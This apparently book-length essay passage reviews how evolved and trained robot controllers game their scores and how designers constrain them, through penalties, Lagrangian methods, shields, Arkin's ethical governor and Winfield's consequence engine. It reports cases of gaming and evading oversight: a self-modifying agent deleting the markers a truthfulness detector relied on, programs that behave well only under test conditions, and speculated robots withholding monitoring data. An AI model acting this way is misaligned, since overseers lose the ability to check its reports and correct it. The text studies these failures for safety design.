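Designers also have to consider what happens when robots share a space but are scored individually. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied this in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, using a physics simulation based on real robots. They placed a food source and a poison source near opposite corners of an arena three metres square. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving over the coloured paper disc beneath each one. In trials of 1,200 time units, a robot gained a point for each unit spent near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. It could also switch on a ring of blue lights, visible to the other robots' cameras, without losing points.

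Each controller had eleven inputs, connected directly to three outputs by 33 weights. Two outputs controlled the tracks and one controlled the light. The population was 1,000 robots in 100 groups of ten. After ten trials, the computer ranked all the robots by individual score, bred the next generation from the best 200, and assigned the offspring to groups at random, so that robots did not share a group with their relatives. Mitri and colleagues ran this process 20 times, for 500 generations each time.

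In a first experiment, the robots were forced to emit light at random half of the time. They soon became good at finding the food and staying beside it, so their random flashes made a bright patch that revealed where the food was. After generation 9, the robots were consistently attracted to blue light.

Mitri and colleagues then let the use of the light evolve too. To measure how much the light revealed, they divided each robot's view into four quarters and ranked these by the amount of blue light in them. While a robot was still looking for the food, they recorded how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest and so on. Calling these four proportions p₁ to p₄, the index of information is

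I = (H_max − H) / H_max, where H = −Σ p ln p

H measures uncertainty about where the food is. When the food is equally often in every quarter, H is at its maximum, H_max = ln 4, and the index I is 0. If the food is always in a quarter of the same rank, I is 1. The index peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. A robot would get that value if, for instance, the food lay in the brightest quarter 50 per cent of the time and in the other three 20, 20 and 10 per cent of the time.

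The index then fell sharply until about generation 46. Only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food at once, and they sometimes pushed one another away, so a robot that lit up while feeding attracted competitors and lost points. After 52 generations the robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

The robots did not all stop lighting up near the food, however. As the light revealed less about where the food was, other robots responded to it less, so a robot that still lit up there lost less by doing so. Selection against the light therefore weakened, and the index settled above zero. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of the robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2 per cent did so for more than half of their time there. When Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through a further experiment, the robots lit up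 less often at the food, but more of them gathered there, and the light revealed about as much as before.

Press coverage called this deception, as in National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*. Mitri and colleagues wrote that the robots concealed or suppressed information, which is more accurate. The robots mainly evolved to emit less light near the food. No robot decided to keep a secret, because each robot's weights were fixed for life and only the selection of which weights to copy changed the behaviour over generations. With only 33 connections running straight from sensors to motors, a controller also had no obvious way to represent what another robot believed. Lehman and colleagues mention something closer to deception. In some cases, when robots had come to treat blue light as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to light up near the poison. Biologists would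 call that dishonest signalling, a term that, as they use it, doesn't require beliefs or intentions.

The experimenters wanted to know how communication evolves under competition, and they expected selection to favour concealment, so the main result also shouldn't count as specification gaming. An engineer who used the same score to get every robot fed would have been disappointed. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, a review, reports that a swarm generally does better at its user's goal when each robot's interest is closer to the group's. Under suitable conditions, evolved robots even help one another at their own expense. Mitri's robots acted against the interests of those around them because the score counted only a robot's own meals. A robot trained only on its own deliveries could come to block hospital lifts in the same way.

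### Software agents and trained robots

Much of the newer evidence comes from software agents, programs that act by writing and running code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, evolved agents that rewrite their own code. Each agent is built around a language model whose weights stay fixed. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads the records of its test results, proposes an improvement and changes its code to make it. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a standard set of software repair problems, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent.

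In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that would stop claiming to have used tools they had never run. The detector for these false claims relied on markers that the agent's code recorded whenever it used a tool. One evolved agent raised its score by removing the markers, although it had been instructed not to, which left the detector unable to identify false claims. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. Even so, this case bears more directly on an artificial conscience than a falling tower does, because the detector judged the agent's truthfulness and relied partly on code that the search could change.

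Other researchers have since built related systems. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several, including an agent that modifies its own tools while working on a task.

None of these agents has a body. A software agent may be able to reach the files that determine its score, but a robot's score usually exists only on the computer that trains it, and the robot may have no action that would change it. Zhang's side experiment shows that an evolving agent can exploit access to its own evaluation, but not that a care robot has such access.

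There is less evidence from trained robots. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2017 experiment with a simulated robot claw being trained to grasp objects. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one in which the claw seemed closer to success, and the training program inferred a reward from their choices. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. The problem arose because people saw the claw from a single camera angle. They were judging its behaviour directly, so the cause was not a formula that left out what the designers cared about.

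A more recent paper, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), describes a simulated arm that earned reward for reaching a target with economical movements. The researchers planted a region in its workspace where the arm could tamper with its reward, as if it were holding down a button. Random movements were very unlikely to reveal this loophole, but a standard learning algorithm consistently found it when the target happened to fall inside the region during training. Because the loophole was planted, the result does not show how often real rewards contain one, but it does show that a learner needs little luck to find one that exists.

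Some well-known examples are illustrations rather than evidence. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats a 2016 thought experiment in which a cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing no mess and therefore closes its cameras.

### Three risks of physical robot evolution

Eiben and colleagues, who introduced the idea of second-order engineering, worry about robots that reproduce and evolve as physical machines. They name three risks, which they call multiplication, maladaptation and domination.

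Maladaptation has the most evidence behind it. Selection for a task can also favour features that help with the task but harm people, as with the imagined robots that take houses apart for their stones. Sims's and Krcah's creatures show that selection will keep a behaviour nobody wanted if it raises the score, and the same mechanism would work in physical robots. The harm to people is still conjecture, as is the more extreme possibility Eiben and colleagues mention, that robots might hurt people who get in the way of their work.

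Multiplication means that robots reproduce so quickly that they use up space, energy or raw materials. This too is conjecture, and the machinery for it hardly exists. When Eiben and colleagues wrote in 2021, no 3D printer could produce a complete robot with its processor, battery, sensors and motors. But controllers already multiply on their own in the laboratory. In the robot groups that Bredeche and colleagues reviewed, robots pass their controllers to others they meet, sometimes without any stated goal. Even without a goal, Bredeche and colleagues point out, controllers compete in how well they spread. A controller that kept its robot driving around and meeting others could become common without doing anything useful, although the number of robots would stay the same.

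There is no experimental evidence for the third risk, domination. Eiben and colleagues imagine robots that become smarter, stronger or emotionally steadier than people and end up kindly arranging our lives, as parents do for a child. They admit that their concerns may seem far-fetched, but argue that people who wait for such problems to appear before thinking about them will probably be too late.

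They also warn that evolving robots could escape human control, for example by ceasing to share the data used to monitor them. There is a precedent in software. Charles Ofria, one of Lehman's co-authors, was studying self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted those that copied faster than their parents. The copying rate eventually rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. When Ofria made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by chance. He finally succeeded by tracking each line of descent and removing any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

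### How far the evidence goes

These collections can't be used to estimate how often evolved or trained controllers go wrong. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and describe the result as a "greatest hits" collection. Many runs go as expected, but they don't make good anecdotes. Khepera, for example, drove around its corridor as its designers had hoped. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, review experiments in which robots needed only a few hundred generations to evolve collision-free movement, homing, and strategies for chasing or escaping one another.

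Some of the surprises were improvements that a designer would lose by ruling out all unexpected behaviour. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small physical robots with two wheels and two light sensors to drive towards a lamp. They wondered whether the robots would evolve the textbook solution of steering smoothly towards the light. Many instead spun their way to the lamp in loops. The spinning robots coped better with high speeds and with differences between individual machines, and they were less likely to get stuck in corners, although their movement looked inefficient.

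Nearly all the undesirable behaviours were harmless. Most occurred in simulation, where they could not injure anyone, and researchers usually fixed them with a better scoring rule or a repaired simulator. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that specification gaming is a nuisance during development, which competent engineers deal with before any robot leaves the laboratory.

A defender of built-in ethics might object that each fix began with somebody noticing the problem, and that the score did not reveal it. Krcah's pole creatures had the best scores in his experiment, and he discovered their absurd behaviour by watching them. People also watched the claw, but were fooled. A care robot's misbehaviour could be even harder to spot, because its records would show a tablet as swallowed whether it was taken willingly or crushed into yoghurt.

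The defender's argument is stronger, but it establishes only that evolution and training sometimes produce behaviour that designers did not want, and that a high score is no evidence that they have avoided it. The cases do not show that such behaviour is usual or that it has injured anyone. The sceptic's remedy offers more protection if the search stops before the robot is released, because engineers then have time to watch what evolved, revise the score and run the search again. If controllers keep changing after deployment, as they do in Bredeche's robot groups, the next loophole may first appear while the robot is working among people.

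## Putting the constraint into selection or training

If a controller harms people because its score omits harm, designers can subtract harm from the score, change the rule for which candidates reproduce so that it accounts for harm, or set a limit on harm that a learning robot must stay within while it pursues its reward. Each method needs a definition of a violation that a computer can count. For a robot that delivers supplies along hospital corridors, the simplest violation to count is physical contact with a person.

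Suppose evolution has produced two controllers for a delivery robot. With controller A, the robot scores 0.80 on deliveries and touches people three times an hour, while with B it scores 0.65 and touches nobody. If selection counts only deliveries, A is selected and its offspring fill the next generation.

### A price on each contact

The simplest change to the fitness function is a penalty:

fitness = task score − λ × violations

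λ is the amount subtracted from the task score for each contact per hour. A's fitness is 0.80 − 3λ and B's is 0.65, so A is fitter when λ is below 0.05.

The figure of 0.05 depends only on the scores of A and B, not on how much a contact hurts. If mutation later produces a controller that scores 0.95 with the same three contacts, it beats B until λ passes 0.10, so a designer who had settled on 0.06 would see the contacts return. *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009) states more generally that the best penalty probably shifts as the population changes. Trained robots have the same problem. *SafeDojo* (2026) warns that under a fixed weight, training can keep favouring high-reward behaviour that breaks the safety limit.

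Setting λ very high causes a different problem, because early candidates are clumsy. One that scores 0.10 with three contacts an hour has a fitness of −0.05 even at λ = 0.05, and −2.90 at λ = 1. A robot that never moves has a higher fitness of 0. The search may then fill with motionless robots and never find one that delivers anything. According to *A quantitative pairwise comparison-based constraint handling technique for constrained optimization* (2023), a workable penalty must be neither too big nor too small, and the right size usually depends on the problem.

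A penalty is also morally weaker than a true ethical constraint, because at any finite λ, a large enough gain in deliveries makes up for touching people. That may be acceptable if the robot only brushes someone's sleeve, but not if it knocks patients over.

### Safe candidates first

A feasibility rule removes the need to set a penalty for violations. When the computer compares two candidates and only one keeps the constraint, that one wins, whatever the scores. If both keep it, the higher score wins, and if both break it, the one with fewer violations wins. A candidate that keeps the constraint and scores 0.05 therefore beats one that breaks it and scores 0.99.

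A motionless robot also beats A under this rule, so the search can stall just as it does under a heavy penalty. Thomas Runarsson and Xin Yao proposed a compromise called stochastic ranking, which *A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems* (2018) presents as a remedy for penalties that are too weak or too strong. The computer sorts the population by comparing neighbours. If either neighbour breaks the constraint, it compares their task scores with probability P_f and their violations the rest of the time. If P_f is 0.4, A has a 40 per cent chance of being placed ahead of B in a single comparison. As P_f approaches zero, the method becomes the feasibility rule.

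A controller that breaks the constraint can't hurt anyone while it exists only in a simulation. Designers can therefore let such controllers reproduce there to pass on their useful traits, and apply the constraint strictly when they choose which controller to install. They can't do this if the robots evolve on the job, because every candidate then controls a real robot among people.

### A limit on expected harm

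Reward learning usually has no rival controllers to rank, so researchers give the robot a cost as well as a reward at each step, for instance a cost of 1 for each contact, and set a limit d on the expected total:

maximise J_R(θ) subject to J_C(θ) ≤ d

θ stands for the controller's weights, J_R for its expected total reward and J_C for its expected total cost. (Most versions give later steps less weight.) This is constrained reinforcement learning, and the usual way to solve the problem is to combine the two totals in one formula, the Lagrangian:

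L(θ, λ) = J_R(θ) − λ(J_C(θ) − d), with λ ≥ 0

This resembles the penalty, except that λ, now called the multiplier, changes during training. The training program alternates between two steps. It adjusts the weights to raise L, and then it updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(θ) − d))

The number α sets the size of the update. While the robot exceeds the limit, λ rises and each contact is penalized more heavily. Once the robot is below the limit, λ falls and the task counts for more. The designer chooses d instead of having to guess λ. Because d is measured in contacts per hour, a hospital can discuss it.

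Suppose training could select only A or B, with a limit of d = 0.5 contacts an hour and α = 0.008. At λ = 0, it selects A. A exceeds the limit by 2.5 contacts an hour, so λ rises by 0.02 a round and reaches 0.06 after three rounds. Training then selects B, which is 0.5 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.004 a round. After three more rounds λ is 0.048 and training selects A again. From then on it selects A one round in six, and contacts average 0.5 an hour, which meets the limit.

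Real training changes the weights gradually and can settle on a controller between A and B. But oscillation is a known problem, and Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, attribute it to multipliers that change more slowly than the controller's weights. To counter it, they subtract a further term, (β/2)(J_C − d)², whenever the cost is over the limit, and raise the multiplier faster when violations are increasing.

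The limit applies only to an average. A robot that touches nobody on nineteen wards and has ten contacts an hour on the twentieth also averages 0.5. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that limits of this kind apply to a whole run and don't guarantee safety at each moment. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead limits the probability that a run includes any collision. It proves that, with high probability, violations during training stay within a bound. Part of the bound shrinks as the number of trial runs grows, but the part that comes from bias in the training program's estimates does not.

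For serious harm, d = 0 seems the natural choice. Costs can't be negative, so an average of zero means no violations. But the multiplier can then only rise, and training may not find a controller that complies. When Ding and colleagues allowed a walking robot to exceed its torque limit in only one sample in 100,000, neither version of their method stayed within all the limits.

### What the constraint costs

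Constraints can reduce performance surprisingly little. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model in simulated homes and counted its safety violations. These included getting stuck in corners, hitting obstacles that had passed out of view, damaging fragile objects, tipping over precarious ones such as a knife on a table edge, and touching dangerous equipment. They compared training on task reward alone, training with the number of violations subtracted from the reward, and training with a Lagrangian method that set a limit on violations.

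| Task | Task reward only | Costs subtracted from reward | Lagrangian with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% success, cost 12.4 | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 86.5%, cost 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

Costs are averages per attempt. The Lagrangian method had the most successes and the lowest cost in every task. Simple subtraction lowered the cost in the finding and fetching tasks but led to many fewer successes.

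These tasks may make the method look better than it is, because bumping into furniture also gets in the way of finding things. Among robots trained on task reward alone, attempts with higher costs failed more often. A and B pose a harder problem, since A delivers more while touching people. Some evidence suggests that the learned caution doesn't depend on success. When Zhang and colleagues set tasks that were nearly impossible to complete, the average cost was 2.2 with the constraint and 71.7 without it.

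None of the five kinds of hazard involves a person. Zhang and colleagues also set the limit at 20 per cent of the cost that the unconstrained robot accumulated, which is convenient for research but doesn't establish how much harm is acceptable. A hospital could not justify a robot that causes four injuries a year on the grounds that an unconstrained one had caused twenty.

Reward learning has a counterpart to the feasibility rule. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) trained a second network to estimate whether the robot could still avoid a violation after a given action. Where the estimate was favourable, training used only the task reward. Elsewhere, training ignored the reward and adjusted the controller only towards safety. In tests on a simulated wheeled robot in a cluttered room, 54 per cent of attempts reached the goal without any violation. When they used the same network to calculate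 a penalty instead, the figure was 33 per cent, and the average cost was 7.8 instead of 6.9. Separating safety from reward therefore worked better than trading one against the other, but 46 per cent of attempts still failed or included a violation.

Ding and colleagues report much lower violation rates for simpler limits. After ordinary training, their simulated four-legged robot exceeded its joint position limit in 8.3 per cent of samples. Their best method reduced this to 0.84 per cent, within the permitted 1 per cent, and earned slightly more reward. A more cautious method reduced it to 0.17 per cent but lost about 6 per cent of the reward. The results also varied with the random seed. Of five training runs with different seeds, two kept every limit, one missed narrowly and two failed, so a single run could easily have produced a failure.

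Designers can also combine training with a check on each action at run time. In *SAGE* (2026), such a check reduced the steps with collisions from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand but lowered task success from 67.3 to 59.3 per cent. Changes to the training then raised success to 71.0 per cent.

### Harm too rare to select against

All these methods depend on violations occurring during the trials. Suppose a third controller, C, takes blind corners fast, and in one trial in a thousand it knocks down somebody behind the corner. If the computer gives each candidate 100 trials, the chance that C completes them all without hurting anyone is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. If it does, its measured violations are zero, so the penalty subtracts nothing, however large λ is, and the feasibility rule classifies C as safe.

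Each generation gives selection another chance to remove C's habit of taking corners fast. About 10 per cent of the controllers with the habit will hit someone during their trials and lose under the feasibility rule. But the habit also speeds up deliveries, and it will spread if the controllers that hit nobody in their trials leave 11 per cent more offspring than careful ones. With fewer trials, a much smaller advantage is enough. Montes-Gonzalez gave his candidates six trials per generation, which would expose a harm this rare in only 0.6 per cent of the controllers that cause it. After release, if each trip carries the same risk as a trial, a robot making twenty trips a day would knock somebody down about every seven weeks.

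Reward learning has the same weakness. If the harm never occurs in training, the estimated cost is zero and the multiplier falls. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that their method needs enough experience close to danger, which is hard to ensure when unsafe events are very rare.

One remedy is to make hazards more common in training than in real life. Zhang and colleagues deliberately filled their simulated homes with hazards. When they trained with the same constraint in single rooms without these hazards, the safety cost on the object-finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and the success rate fell from 86.5 to 64.5 per cent.

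Another is to search for rare failures and keep them as test cases. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) evolved very small networks to balance a pole on a cart and to fly a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. They combined evolution with the Lagrangian approach by subtracting multiplier terms from each candidate's fitness. The search first finds a controller that satisfies the constraints in a fixed set of scenarios, each with its own starting position and disturbances. A checking program then tests this controller in many new, randomly drawn scenarios. If it fails in any of them, they add those scenarios to the fixed set and restart the search, so a failure found only once by chance affects all later selection. When the checker finds no more failures, they can state with a chosen confidence that the probability of failure is below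 a chosen bound, but only for scenarios of the kind they draw.

Designers can also score near misses, which happen more often than collisions. Tayal and Nambi had a vision-language model rate camera images on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle was and whether the robot was heading towards it. When they used only a signal for actual collisions, the wheeled robot became more cautious. Its average safety penalty fell from 6.9 to 2.8, but its rate of reaching the goal without a violation also fell, from 54 to 31 per cent. The detailed ratings made this robot more useful but less safe, and a hospital might reasonably prefer the cautious version.

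These methods work only for dangers the simulator can produce. If the designers of C's simulator never put anyone behind a corner, neither extra trials nor a larger penalty will reveal the harm.

### From simulation to the real world

A penalty affects selection or training only after a violation. Nobody would let a robot knock people down to teach it not to, so the violations have to happen in simulation, and the controller learns the constraint from simulated people and floors.

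Ding and colleagues trained a robot arm in simulation to fit a gear onto a shaft, with contact forces above 15 newtons allowed in fewer than 0.2 per cent of samples. On the real arm, the average peak force in successful trials was 53.4 newtons after ordinary training, 28.7 with the basic version of their method and 21.5 with the improved one. Peak forces therefore averaged well over 15 newtons even with the constraint, though this doesn't prove that the arm broke the limit, which permitted occasional higher forces. The constrained arm succeeded in 80 per cent of 20 tests, against 30 per cent after ordinary training. Ding and colleagues call their constraints soft and say that performance on the real robot depends heavily on an accurate simulation.

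Engineers try to narrow the gap between simulation and physical robots by adding random variation to the simulation. Cao and colleagues varied the simulated sensor readings by about 5 per cent and the motor commands by about 1 per cent, and their evolved controllers then worked on a physical cart and quadrotor without further training. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports similar direct transfer to a humanoid robot and a small drone. Zhang and colleagues moved a trained controller to a two-armed robot and found that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they provide demonstration videos rather than violation rates.

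These trials are encouraging for balance, obstacles and contact forces, which engineers can model with known physics. Patients are harder to model because a simulated patient steps aside or freezes in the doorway only if a programmer thought to include that behaviour. A controller may also learn to rely on people moving out of its way.

### Inheriting the constraint

If controllers keep evolving after release, as in the robot groups that exchange controllers while they work, later generations must also inherit the constraint. Eiben and colleagues discuss this as value loading, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which means giving a robot properties that keep it from setting goals that are risky for people. Their example is a robot that has no goal of reproducing independently, and so will not resist a rule that all new robots must come from a central facility.

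In an evolving line, mutation can change such a value. Suppose each birth has a 1 per cent chance of damaging the constraint, and the damage does not affect selection. The chance that a line still has the constraint intact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, after 100 generations and 5 per cent after 300. The loss is faster if the constraint interferes with the task. If selection after release counts only deliveries, a descendant of B that mutates back to A's behaviour scores 0.80 instead of 0.65 and outbreeds relatives that still have the constraint.

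Eiben and colleagues therefore call for new technology that combines unchangeable values with adaptable features, but they do not say how to build it. The obvious way is to exclude some of the network's weights from mutation, but everything around those weights can still change. A protected circuit that stops the motors when it receives a signal for "person ahead" does nothing if mutations elsewhere weaken the signal. The robot's body can evolve too. A rule to start braking a metre from a person may be safe for one robot but not for a heavier descendant that needs two metres to stop.

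*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) considers similar protections for robots that keep improving themselves after deployment. It suggests checking each proposed update against safety standards, in addition to checking actions. People could pause the process, return the robot to a known good earlier state, and protect hard safety rules from modification. The paper also treats forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old, as a safety problem. But checking an update relies on a model of the world, which can become less reliable as the robot changes.

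Eiben and colleagues would also have the central facility screen each new robot for its values. Before building a robot, staff could test its genotype, the inherited specification the facility builds from, and destroy any that fails. This is an advantage over biological breeding, since a computer can record and inspect every genotype and the whole family tree. But staff can't predict behaviour from weights well enough for the genotype test to replace trials of the finished robot. Those trials miss rare harms for the same reason that selection does, and a screen of 100 trials would pass C nine times out of ten.

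Controllers can also evolve to evade screening. Those that behave well only under test conditions can pass the screen and leave offspring, as happened with Charles Ofria's self-copying programs. Eiben and colleagues expect that people will have to keep adjusting their controls to stay ahead, as in an evolutionary arms race. They think it very unlikely that robots would reproduce outside the facility, but suggest controlling the supply of some ingredient that every new robot needs. They are more concerned about losing monitoring data, and propose a compulsory recorder like those in aircraft.

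Finally, Eiben and colleagues worry that fond owners might give extra energy to robots with big eyes or endearing sounds, or that people might spare such robots when they ought to be switched off. Selection would then favour those features. People might also come to see evolved robots as a form of life and think it wrong to destroy them. Eiben and colleagues take that moral question seriously and admit that it could limit the use of the controls they recommend.

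## A separate module that checks each action

If mutation can damage a constraint inside an evolving network, engineers can try keeping the constraint outside the network. They write a second program by hand and place it between the controller and the motors, where it checks every action the controller proposes. Mutation and training can keep changing the controller without changing this program, because it isn't part of the genotype or the trained weights.

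Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) point out in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* that engineers can examine a separate ethical layer without untangling the rest of the controller, and can try to prove things about it formally. Because the module works when the robot acts, it can also guard against harms that never came up in training. For example, a rule against driving fast into an occupied doorway applies even if nobody stood in a doorway during training.

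*Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2024) argues for checks during operation because some agents change. A check before deployment tests whether the agent's rules guarantee good behaviour later. Once the agent learns new rules, the result may no longer hold, and repeating the full check each time it learns can be difficult or impossible. Costantini would monitor only the conditions a designer has chosen, to limit the load on the system, and would attach a countermeasure to each. She compares the result to the restraining bolt that owners fit to droids in *Star Wars*. Someone still has to specify what to monitor, and she cites earlier researchers who called this the biggest bottleneck.

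### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, and his colleagues designed the best-known module of this kind around 2009. The US Army funded the work, which was intended for armed drones. They called the module an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The module permits, blocks or alters each attack that the drone's controller proposes.

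The governor first turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". It then compares them with a stored list of constraints, starting with the prohibitions. Many prohibitions come from the laws of war, and changing those requires two-key permission. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack. If none does, it looks for an obligation to attack, usually in the mission's rules of engagement, and lets the drone fire only if it finds one.

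An attack that passes both tests may still be out of proportion. The governor therefore searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that is expected to do the least harm to bystanders and buildings, discarding any combination that would break a prohibition. If even the best option would do more damage than the target's importance justifies, the governor blocks the attack. Whenever it blocks an attack, it reports why, so that the planning software or a human commander can try something else.

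Arkin's team demonstrated this in simulation, with a controller set to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor altered the attack by selecting a release point that spared both buildings, although the people in the taxi might still die.

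These runs show that the logic works as designed. They show little about how the governor would perform in a war, because the simulation supplied the facts. The team openly assumed that a machine would one day tell combatants from civilians accurately enough. The hardest ethical judgement was in a small table that set the acceptable collateral damage for five levels of military necessity and permitted even high damage at the highest level. The designers called these values hypothetical. Somebody would have to choose real ones for a deployed drone, and the governor would apply them reliably even if they were bad.

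In an interview with Robohub, Arkin said he believed the same framework could serve personal care robots, and that his group had already developed an "intervening" governor for health care.

### Shields for robots that are still learning

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applies the idea to controllers that are still being trained. The designer writes a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". One such rule is "always, if a person is in the doorway, the robot is outside it". An algorithm uses the rule and a simplified model of the surroundings to build a shield, a module that corrects any action that would lead to a breach.

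To prevent a breach, the shield may have to forbid an action that is harmless in itself. Suppose a delivery robot is in a corridor divided into squares. It can move 0, 1 or 2 squares each second, but it can slow down by only one square from one second to the next. A person is standing still ahead of it, with two free squares between them. Moving two squares wouldn't hit the person, but it would put the robot right in front of them, and the robot would have to move one more square before it could stop. The shield must therefore forbid moving two squares and allow moving one. With three free squares, it could allow two.

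The controller doesn't have to learn anything about stopping distances for this to work. A shield depends only on the rule, the model of the surroundings, and the controller's inputs and outputs, so engineers can use it with a network that nobody understands. In most of the experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the shield also improved learning, perhaps because the learner spent less time on disastrous actions.

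To build a shield, designers need at least a rough model of which actions are unsafe in which circumstances. The paper argues that this is unavoidable if the safe actions depend on the surroundings. The shield's guarantee holds only as far as this model is right. If the person in the corridor starts walking towards the robot, for example, three free squares are too few, and a shield that assumes people stand still would let the robot hit her. Tayal and Nambi's second network, which also estimated whether the robot could still avoid a violation, had to learn this from experience with danger, whereas a shield needs no such experience.

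### A robot that simulates what happens next

A module that only checks proposed actions can do little about harm caused by inaction. Suppose a robot is delivering linen and someone nearby is about to walk into a hole. The controller proposes continuing the delivery, which breaks no rule unless a designer anticipated this kind of situation and wrote one for it.

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a module called a consequence engine, which they describe in *Towards an Ethical Robot*. The engine itself lists the robot's possible next actions and simulates each one a few seconds ahead, together with the movements of any person nearby. It then scores the danger to the robot and to the person separately, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). Further logic compares the scores and passes the preferred actions to the controller. The robot can run normally without the engine, which works alongside the controller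 and overrides it when necessary.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a robot and a human who are both near a hole:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls in |

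If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous to the human. Here the human's score varies with the robot's action, so the robot moves ahead right and collides with her, although two other actions would have kept the robot completely safe.

This rule resembles Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, under which a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It is very strong, because any difference in the human's score triggers the second branch. As written, the robot would drive into the hole to spare her a danger of 1. A safety engineer might be more troubled that the robot deliberately hits a person based on a prediction, because if the simulation is wrong and she was about to stop at the edge, the robot has hurt her needlessly.

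### The experiment with the hole

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, the small wheeled robots that Montes-Gonzalez simulated. Robot A, named after Asimov, had the consequence engine, and robot H stood in for the human. The hole was virtual, a 60-centimetre square in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres, and H could not detect it. But H steered away from obstacles, so A could save it by getting in its way.

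The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed. The engine began a new round every half second, so each round had about 300 seconds of simulated time, enough to simulate about 30 actions for ten seconds each. The actions were moves to points on a grid around the hole and A's destination. Because there were so many, the researchers calculated their scores from an attraction towards A's destination and a stronger one towards any robot in danger.

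When A was alone in the arena, it steered around the hole every time. In every run where H headed for the hole, A left its route, moved into H's path to make H swerve away, and then continued to its destination.

The researchers then added a second stand-in, H2, and started both at the same distance from the hole. A saved at least one of them in 19 of 33 runs (about 58 per cent), including 3 (9 per cent) in which it saved both. It saved neither in the other 14, though it had never failed with only one robot at risk.

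In the failed run that Winfield and colleagues describe, the engine favoured neither robot, and A tried to rescue both at once until it was too late to reach either. This was likely because the engine started each round afresh, so A's move towards H did not commit it to continuing that way half a second later. With only one robot at risk, the fresh start was useful because it corrected errors in the earlier prediction. Many of the successes came from noise. The robots never started at exactly the same place or moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one of them first, and A set off towards it. If A got there early enough, it could save the other one too. On his blog, Winfield (2014) describes one failure as showing "dithering".

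Winfield and colleagues decided not to add a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought such a rule should have ethical grounds and engineers shouldn't settle it by themselves. This seems too scrupulous when nothing distinguishes the two. Picking one at random and sticking with it treats both equally, and A's record with a single robot suggests that this approach would usually have saved at least one. Ethicists have more to contribute when the two differ, for instance when one is a child or is easier to reach.

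Winfield claimed only to have built a "minimally ethical robot", and said that an ethicist might not accept it as ethical at all. The experiment still shows that a simple robot can put its task aside to prevent harm it did not cause. A governor or a shield would have needed a rule written for that purpose.

### Humanoids with an ethical layer

In their 2017 work, Vanderelst and Winfield moved the idea to NAO, a humanoid robot about 60 centimetres tall. They describe a typical robot controller as having three levels, which set goals, divide them into tasks and turn the tasks into movements. Their ethical layer sits on top and can, in principle, check proposals from all three. For example, it could simulate both delivering a package to a room and opening the door on the way.

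The experiments were much simpler. The room had two marked places, one of them dangerous. A second NAO stood in for the human and could give spoken orders. The robot chose its destination from the two places and up to three points on the human's predicted path. The researchers wanted it to follow Asimov's ranking of human safety first, then obedience, then self-preservation.

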